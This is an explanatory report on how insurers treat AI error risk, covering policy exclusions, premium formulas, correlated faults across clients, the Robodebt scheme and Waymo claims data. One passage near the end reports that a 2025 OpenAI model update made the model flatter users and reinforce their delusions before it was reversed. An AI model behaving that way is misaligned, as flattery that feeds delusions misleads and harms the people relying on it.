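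Nobody seems to have published how many policies have an AI exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusion forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the forms took effect, the co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo sells separate AI cover, so it gains customers when other insurers exclude AI.

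### Professional liability exclusions

W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has written an AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and for policies covering company directors and people who manage benefit plans. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by any person or entity, and to a failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. An accountant who relied on a client's AI-written inventory report could therefore lose her coverage even if she didn't use AI herself.

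The exclusion doesn't depend on whether anyone reviewed the work. A lawyer who reads every AI draft would still be uninsured for a mistake in one. In *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, Jeziorski (2026) describes a different kind of clause, which excludes unvetted machine-learning decisions. He writes that insurers increasingly cite such clauses to deny claims over AI output. A clause like this would make review a condition of cover. Jeziorski works for an insurance broker that could earn money from replacement cover, and he doesn't say how many claims have been denied.

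Insurance Insider names Hamilton and Berkley among the insurers changing professional policies. It describes lawyers as the first target of sweeping AI exclusions and says similar wording is spreading to architects and medical facilities. *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026), from Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, treats a broad exclusion as a practical problem in March 2026 but argues customers may be able to negotiate it. These examples show that such exclusions now appear outside regulatory filings, but not how common they are. Gallagher's technology specialist in Canada expects errors-and-omissions insurers to hesitate, because none wants to be first and many would rather see some claims.

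Courts might not enforce the broadest AI exclusions in full. They read exclusions narrowly, and United Policyholders, a group that represents insurance customers, argues that a malpractice claim could still be covered if enforcing the exclusion would leave the customer with little of the cover it had bought. This argument gets stronger as AI spreads through ordinary software, because an exclusion for any use of AI could then apply to almost everything a firm does. But the firm would have to pay for a dispute with its insurer while also dealing with its client's claim.

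An insurer can also cap cover for AI losses instead of excluding them. CSIS describes policies where the cap is a small fraction of the overall limit. The table shows how such a cap could affect a law firm. In this example, a contract error costs a client $200,000, one error in ten leads to a successful claim, and each claim costs another $40,000 to defend. The firm has a $10,000 deductible. A check costs $50 and catches 70% of errors.

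| AI cover | Firm pays per claim | Insurer pays per claim | Firm's average loss per error | Firm's break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $10,000 | $230,000 | $1,000 | 1 in 14 |
| $100,000 limit, including defense | $140,000 | $100,000 | $14,000 | 1 in 200 |
| None | $240,000 | $0 | $24,000 | 1 in 340 |

The break-even error rate is about 1 in 2,900 when everyone's losses are counted, including those of clients who never claim. The earlier private estimates included the insurer's payments, but a small firm's premium barely depends on how carefully it works, so a partner deciding whether to read a draft may think only of the deductible. By that reasoning, an AI exclusion in its insurance policy makes a firm check more. The exclusion also leaves the client worse off if the firm can't pay. A firm with $90,000 that spent $40,000 on its defense would have $50,000 left for a client who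 had lost $200,000.

CSIS also reproduces a table that makes AI cover look scarcer than it is. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, adapted it from work by the broker Aon. The table compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a firm usually needs only one policy to cover a given loss. If an employment policy covers claims over biased hiring software and the other seven don't, the table shows seven exclusions even though the employer is insured.

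### Human mistakes and system faults

Even if a professional liability policy never mentions AI, it may be unclear whether it covers errors in unreviewed work. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, summarize a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London. Under the report's distinction, an errors-and-omissions insurer may be willing to cover a professional's failure to notice an AI error, but would not cover a fault in the firm's own systems. A lawyer who reads an AI draft and misses a wrong date has made the first kind of error. If nobody reads the draft, an insurer could argue that the system was at fault, because no person failed to notice anything. The firm could answer that deciding not to read it was itself a professional mistake.

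The report also raises the problem of one AI fault that harms many clients, because the insurer must decide whether that is one claim or many. Suppose a system makes the same error in 40 tax returns and each client loses $50,000, for a total of $2 million. The firm's policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per claim, with a $3 million annual limit. Ignoring defense costs, if the insurer counts 40 claims, the firm pays $400,000 and the insurer pays $1.6 million. If it counts one claim, the insurer pays $1 million, the firm pays the $10,000 deductible, and the firm or its clients bear the remaining $990,000.

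If each of the 40 clients had lost only $10,000, the firm would instead prefer that their losses count as one claim. It would then pay only the $10,000 deductible. If they counted as 40 claims, it would pay the entire $400,000, because no claim would exceed the deductible.

### Medical, legal and accounting insurers

Physicians seem to have the clearest assurance of insurance cover. Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics (2025) in October that the insurer had no exclusion for AI and would defend and potentially indemnify a physician if AI played a role in a claim. In the company's February video *How Is AI Changing Malpractice Insurance and Risk?* (2026), she says less specifically that it continues to support and defend physicians as new technology arrives. She also said that some other insurers were adding AI terms, which may treat FDA-approved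 tools differently from experimental ones. These statements do not establish whether a policy would cover a claim if an AI system treated a patient without any physician taking part.

Lawyers face the most varied insurance terms. At least two insurers have changed the wording of their professional policies, but Snape reports that the market remains fairly stable because plenty of insurers want the business. A firm offered a policy with a broad exclusion may therefore be able to find another insurer.

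Accounting Today reported in April 2026 that accountants' insurers had seen no AI claims. No insurer's published figures seem to confirm this, and a lack of claims by April would show little about returns prepared with AI that spring. The insurers' advice assumes that people stay involved. CalCPA carries guidance from CAMICO that describes AI as a professional tool subject to human oversight. CPAI's *Drafting an AI Policy that Actually Works*, from an insurance program for accountants, recommends that firms list permitted and forbidden uses and consider telling clients about AI in their engagement letters. Such advice isn't a condition of cover, but a client's lawyer could use it to argue that a careful firm would have reviewed the work.

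### What insurers ask about review

Insurers have begun to ask firms how they use AI. Francis-Pike and colleagues describe questionnaires about acceptable uses, staff training and human review, and expect firms with good controls to get better prices and terms. EPIC's survey author told Snape that many malpractice insurers ask law firms extra questions even where the formal application hasn't changed. An industry source quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* was more cautious, calling AI governance a "directional rather than formalized" basis for underwriting.

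Insurers have so far been reported to ask whether a firm has a review process, not how many errors its reviewers catch. A firm that had tested 30,000 cases and moved to reviewing only a sample would have to answer that a person does not review all its AI output. It might then get worse terms for safer work than a firm whose reviewers look at all the output and approve everything, unless the insurer looked at its test results.

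A firm also has to keep its answers to its insurer accurate. If it says that a lawyer reads every AI draft when its lawyers have already stopped doing so, the insurer may be able to contest a claim or cancel the policy from its start. The firm in the table would then pay $240,000 for a claim that it expected to cost $10,000.

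## What insurers' prices for AI risk reveal

An insurer that agrees to pay for AI errors has to estimate how often they will happen and what they will cost. Its premium should therefore contain information that a single firm can't get from its own small sample of work. But the premium also includes charges unrelated to the average number of errors, and insurers publish almost nothing about how they price AI.

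### How to build an AI premium

Trout and colleagues propose a formula for pricing insurance on AI systems that act with little supervision:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected cost of claims. *Severity* is the average cost of an incident, *probability* is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and *exposure* is the amount of use. To estimate severity, an insurer can look at what similar human mistakes cost and have testers try to make the system fail, to see how bad a failure could get. Claims are scarce, and a model may be obsolete before the claims against it close, so the insurer can estimate probability by running the system on realistic tasks and counting the failures. Insurers usually judge exposure by a customer's revenue or size, but Trout and colleagues prefer to measure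 how much the customer uses the AI system.

The other three terms in the numerator are adjustments. The *system* factor falls if the AI system has good safeguards, and the *sector* factor is higher in finance than in managing a shop's stock. The *accumulation* factor accounts for the risk that one fault harms many customers at once.

Suppose an AI system completes 100,000 tasks a year, one task in 2 million leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $200,000, including defense (all figures are invented). The insurer can expect to pay $10,000 a year. It multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards and by 1.25 for a risky sector, which cancel out. It then applies an accumulation factor of 1.4, which raises the figure to $14,000. If its profit margin is 30% of the premium, the premium is $20,000.

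The formula has no term for salaries and commissions, so the "profit margin" has to cover them. It can also count a safeguard twice. If testers measured the failure rate with the safeguard switched on, the probability already reflects it, and discounting for it again would make the premium too low. Trout and colleagues call the formula schematic and don't give values for its factors.

Several of the report's authors could profit from a larger AI insurance market. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and certifies AI systems against its own standard, and the report recommends that insurers reward certification. Other authors work for insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers. The formula is ordinary insurance arithmetic, but the report's forecast that large companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by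 2030 deserves more caution.

### From a premium back to an error rate

Someone who knows only the $20,000 premium can try to estimate the claim rate from it. If the insurer expects to spend half the premium on claims that average $200,000, it expects 0.05 claims a year, or one every 20 years. At 100,000 tasks a year, that is one claim per 2 million tasks.

Most errors never become claims, so the material error rate is higher than this. If 2% of material errors lead to a claim, 0.05 claims a year means 2.5 material errors a year, or 1 in 40,000 tasks. That is just low enough for the system to renew even methotrexate without review, since the break-even rate for that task is 1 in 39,000. If only 0.2% lead to a claim, the same premium corresponds to an error rate of 1 in 4,000, about ten times too high for methotrexate.

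The premium also leaves out errors that cost less than the deductible. If the firm pays the first $50,000 of each claim and four in five claims are smaller than that, claims are five times as frequent as the premium implies. A policy limit hides the size of the largest losses. If clients lose $1 million on average but the insurer never pays more than $200,000 per claim, dividing the $10,000 by the clients' average loss would suggest one claim a century instead of one every 20 years.

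The price of a policy does not reflect the errors it excludes, which can be the ones a firm most wants to know about. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, including hallucinations, because one such fault could affect many customers. A policy with that exclusion could be cheap even if the model often invented facts. The exclusion could also be hard to enforce. To find out whether the model or the firm's own setup caused an error, an investigator might have to resend the request to the model without the firm's software, which would require good records.

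Charges for uncertainty have the opposite effect and make errors look more common than they are. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, set premiums with this rule:

Premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is an ordinary markup and λ is the charge for bad outcomes. In the example, a claim occurs in the worst 5% of years, so the average loss in those years is $200,000. With no markup and λ at 0.05, the premium is again $20,000. With λ at 0.3, a value that Xu and colleagues test, it is $70,000. Someone who assumed that half of that premium covered claims would infer 0.175 claims a year, 3.5 times the true figure. An insurer with many unrelated customers would need a smaller charge, because the customers' bad years rarely coincide.

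Comparing two quotes from the same insurer avoids some of these problems. A firm could ask for one quote with every output reviewed and another with none reviewed, on otherwise identical terms. If the quotes were $20,000 and $50,000 for 100,000 tasks, the insurer would be charging 30 cents a task for the extra risk. The total loss could still be far higher than this charge, but the firm would learn how much the insurer thinks review is worth.

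### AI cover on sale

*Affirmative cover* is insurance that explicitly includes AI losses. Trout and colleagues report that it is still rare, and that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from policies that don't mention AI. The table lists some of the affirmative cover on sale, with the limits reported by CSIS.

| Provider | What it covers | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
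| Munich Re | An AI system performing worse than an agreed threshold | – |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | AI systems that AIUC has certified | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | – |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, misuse of training data and violations of the EU's AI Act | – |

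Armilla, AIUC and Testudo sell policies on behalf of larger insurers, which carry the risk. Armilla's backers include the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis, and AIUC's policies come from Beazley. AXA XL's cover is an addition to a cyber policy and applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, so it would not cover an accounting firm that uses ChatGPT.

Munich Re's cover, which dates from 2018, is the closest to insurance against a high error rate. The insurer and the customer agree on a measure, such as the share of documents a system misreads, and a threshold, and the insurer pays if the result is worse than the threshold. A bookkeeping firm could in principle set the threshold at one error in 140, the break-even rate for categorizing a payment. The premium would then depend on how likely the system was to exceed that rate. It could be low for a system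 that reliably made one error in 200 tasks and higher for one that averaged one in 300 but varied a lot from month to month.

None of these providers seems to have published its premiums, claims or loss ratios. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by a consultant to insurers, calls claims sparse and the total premium for dedicated AI cover "immaterial". Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, a US research institute, found that no insurer had filed a standalone AI policy in the *admitted market*, which consists of insurers licensed by the state. Specialist insurers can often sell outside this market without filing their policy wording or rates.

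Even the scope of cover is hard to establish from public information. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 policies, additions and exclusions. They worked mostly from product descriptions instead of contracts, so they treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

Insurers don't seem to have published any discount on AI coverage for human review, though they do reward precautions in other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for excellent security in cyber insurance, and premiums that differ by up to about 40% between nuclear plants based on engineers' safety reports. They also suggest that AI insurers should ask how often reviewers overrule the system.

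Even a large discount on premiums would pay for very little review. If a firm pays a $20,000 premium to cover 100,000 tasks, or 20 cents a task, a 40% discount would save it $8,000. That is enough for 160 reviews at $50 each, while reviewing every task would cost $5 million. A discount could therefore persuade a firm to check a small sample, but not every task.

Insurance Thought Leadership also questions the tests used to set the prices, because Armilla and AIUC evaluate the systems they help insure. An insurer that scores a bad system too generously eventually pays for the mistake in claims, but an agent that earns commission and passes the risk to another company may lose much less.

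### One fault, many clients

Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated. A fire in one accountant's office doesn't make a fire in another's more likely, so an insurer with thousands of customers can predict its yearly costs quite well. AI can produce *correlated errors*, which have a shared cause and affect many clients at once. Trout and colleagues write that three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use.

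Xu and colleagues show what a shared fault does to an insurer. Let q be the chance of a shared fault in a given year, A the average loss per policy in a normal year, and B the average loss per policy in a year with the fault. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

q(1 − q)(B − A)²

The variance has two parts. One comes from losses that customers suffer independently, and it shrinks as the insurer sells more policies. The other comes from whether the fault happens at all, and selling more policies doesn't reduce it.

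Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault that raises the average loss per policy from $1,000 to $100,000. The mean loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,990. As the insurer sells more policies, the variance of the average loss approaches 0.01 × 0.99 × $99,000², which gives a standard deviation of about $9,850. This is about five times the mean, and selling more policies cannot reduce it further.

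The table compares this with a case where all errors are separate. In both cases, a policy has a 1.99% chance of a $100,000 loss in any year. In the shared-fault case, 1% of policies suffer that loss in a normal year, and all of them do in a year with the fault.

| Policies sold | Standard deviation per policy, separate errors | Standard deviation per policy, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
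| 100 | $1,400 | $9,900 |
| 10,000 | $140 | $9,850 |

A customer can't tell the two cases apart from its own losses, because each policy has the same chance of the same loss. An insurer with 10,000 policies can expect losses of about $20 million a year in either case, but with a shared fault it could owe $1 billion at once. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, so even a developer's insurance could be far too small for a fault of this size.

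The insurer must hold enough money to cover a bad year, and investors expect a return on it. An 8% annual return on about $980 million would cost $7,840 per policy. The premium would then be about $9,800 before expenses, although the expected loss is only $1,990. Treating the whole premium as expected claims would overestimate the cost of errors fivefold.

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed many people through a single fault, though it used a fixed rule and no AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took welfare recipients' yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gave her A$500 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$6,500 of income while on benefits. Staff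 had previously investigated such mismatches. Once the government automated the process, the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In 2021 an Australian federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the debts and pay A$112 million, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. An insurer that had covered each of these claims as a separate risk would have badly misjudged its exposure.

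A fault that affects every case is also the easiest kind for a reviewer to find. If she checks one case in 20 and catches 70% of errors, she will find it after about 29 cases on average. Sampling therefore protects much better against shared faults than against rare, scattered errors, as long as somebody acts on what the reviewer finds. In March 2017 a member of an Australian tribunal ruled that income averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using the method until late 2019.

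Some features of the AI market limit shared losses. Trout and colleagues point out that developers offer several models with different weaknesses, and that most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another developer. A backup helps during an outage, but not when a model gives a plausible wrong answer that nobody notices. Developers can also correct a fault quickly. In 2025 OpenAI made a model more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions.

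Firms that stop reviewing AI work can create a correlated loss by doing so. Hinton lists "legal shock" among RAND's sources of accumulated risk. A legal shock is a ruling that exposes many companies at once to claims over a widespread practice. If a court held that sending out unreviewed AI tax returns was negligent, every firm that had stopped checking could face claims for past errors, even if each used a different model. Under claims-made insurance, those claims would fall on the policies in force after the ruling.

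### Pricing each task

Xu and colleagues also argue that insurers should price each task separately, because a model that does no harm in a test environment can do a great deal of harm in a financial system. Their method scores each action in an AI agent's log, mainly by whether anyone could undo it. It then estimates the loss from the score, the customer's assets and the policy's terms.

In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, a single price for all customers of the same AI product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Task-level pricing cut this error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per task, while some financial customers paid up to $55,000 too little. In the model, low-risk customers then leave, which pushes up the price for everyone else.

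The same method can be used to decide when a person should step in. A task goes to review when the expected reduction in claims exceeds the cost of the check, which is the break-even rule applied to a single task. On 1,000 logs from real AI coding work, the method matched the protection of a panel of AI reviewers while sending 18.8% of tasks for review instead of 51.3%. Compared with no intervention, it cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

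Xu and colleagues generated these dollar losses with rules rather than taking them from real claims. The rules turn a log and a customer profile into a loss, using public incidents to set the scale. Expert auditors accepted 295 of 300 labels, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. The pricing method also uses much of the same information as the rules, which explains part of its accuracy. On 5,000 coding logs, the underlying risk score would rank a risky run above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

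The simulation is more useful as a warning that insurers can still have a very bad year when their prices are accurate. Even when premiums included a large charge for bad outcomes, they covered claims and administrative costs in only 79.8% of cases, and the higher prices drove some customers away.

### Four explanations for exclusions

Many insurers have sought permission to exclude AI losses, sometimes with wording that applies to any use of AI. The expectation of expensive losses probably does not explain these exclusions by itself, because an insurer that can estimate heavy losses usually raises its price instead. Florida's malpractice insurers, for example, charge obstetricians very high prices but still cover them.

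The litigation figures are also weak evidence about professional errors. CSIS cites data from Testudo showing that the cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth started from a very small base. According to Hinton, 150 of the 249 such lawsuits that RAND examined concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Those disputes provide little evidence of how often AI makes mistakes in work such as preparing tax returns.

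*Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, from the insurer Chubb, tells customers that the main difficulty is greater severity, correlation and uncertainty, not just more incidents. The document is partly marketing, but it suggests that at least one large insurer worries less about how often AI fails than about how bad and how widespread a failure could be.

A second explanation is that insurers lack the data to set a price. EconoFact reports that they have no reliable record of incidents to predict losses from. Participants in a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey mostly relied on "views and opinions rather than data", and insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI at all. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that existing AI evaluations aren't fit for underwriting, because they measure performance in controlled tests, while losses happen in use.

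CSIS is less clear about which data are missing. It cites an assessment in which generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability. Its summary of key judgments lists loss frequency among the three, but its detailed discussion lists the average size of a loss instead. An insurer that knew how often AI errors led to claims would have part of what it needs to set a price, even if it didn't know what those claims cost.

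Insurers can sometimes estimate a risk without much data. Before there was much experience with nuclear power, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report put it at once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, according to Trout and colleagues. But nuclear insurers had only a small number of plants to inspect, and from 1957 the US government agreed to cover the largest losses. AI insurers would have to assess thousands of firms that use AI in different ways.

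The third explanation, correlation, fits the low limits on AI policies. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Correlation explains the broadest exclusions less well, because an insurer worried only about shared faults could exclude those and still cover a lawyer who overlooks a single wrong date in an AI draft.

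The last explanation for the exclusions is that insurers are bargaining over who pays. An insurer that removes AI losses from a general policy can charge separately to put them back, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand". An insurer can also file an exclusion without using it, as AIG did, and keep the option for future negotiations. If bargaining is the main motive, we can learn almost nothing about error rates from the exclusions.

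These four explanations can all be partly true, and different ones can apply to different insurers. For professional work, missing data and correlation have the most support. High expected losses have the least so far, because few claims exist. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish the four.

| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| High expected losses | More or costlier claims per task than human work produces, and high loss ratios even after price rises |
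| Missing data | Lower prices for firms that share test results, and wider cover as records accumulate |
| Correlation | Cover returning for ordinary errors while limits and exclusions remain for shared faults |
| Bargaining | Insurers dropping exclusions on request or for a small fee, especially where many compete |

### Evidence from cyber insurance and driverless cars

Cyber insurance also began, in the late 1990s, with narrow policies and low limits. Over the next two decades, insurers excluded more digital losses from general policies while a separate cyber market grew. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to develop the same way and think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They put the US cyber insurance market at $16.6 billion, but Trout and colleagues give about the same figure for the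 whole world.

This history fits both explanations, missing data and bargaining, because a separate product lets insurers collect better records and also charge more. The growth of cyber insurance doesn't show that insurers learned to measure the risk well. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover more than on their customers' security. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, applicants often claimed to use multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, when they hadn't set it up properly. Insurers began to verify such answers only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. A firm's statement that it reviews all AI output could be just as unreliable.

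Differences between insurers' results are more informative than the size of the market. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratio between the best and worst quarters of the groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, including defense costs. This suggests that some insurers chose safer customers or required better precautions, though luck matters in any single year. If AI insurers' results varied as much, better data could make the risk easier to price. If they instead all had good years and then heavy losses together, correlation between losses would better explain why the risk is hard to price.

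Cyber insurance also shows why premiums can be a poor measure of harm. Trout and colleagues estimate that it covers only 1% to 10% of cyber losses across the economy, so insured losses would understate the total by a factor of 10 to 100.

Driverless cars provide the kind of claims data that professional AI lacks. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and the driverless-taxi company Waymo published a study of 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a person at the wheel. The cars had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims. At human drivers' rates, the same distance would have produced about 78 property damage claims and 26 bodily injury claims. Two injury claims is a small number, but even the 95% upper bound of 6.3 is less than a quarter of the human figure. Waymo helped write the study and benefits from the result, but it is harder for a company to define liability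 claims in its own favor than to do the same with its own count of errors.

The study had data on miles driven, claims, and a human baseline for similar driving. An insurer could collect the same information for legal work by recording how many matters firms handled, whether anyone reviewed them, and which ones led to claims. Oregon's lawyers have about one paid claim per 11,700 matters. The study's injury comparison had 26 expected claims at the human rate. To repeat it for legal work, an insurer would need records of about 300,000 unreviewed matters and would have to wait several years for the claims to arrive. It would still miss errors that clients never noticed, and legal errors go unnoticed much more often than car crashes do.

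Such data could show whether AI causes more claims than people do, but they would be much less useful for estimating the risk of a fault shared by every copy of a system. A fleet of self-driving cars could drive 25 million miles with very few crashes and then receive a software update that made every car brake too late on the same day.
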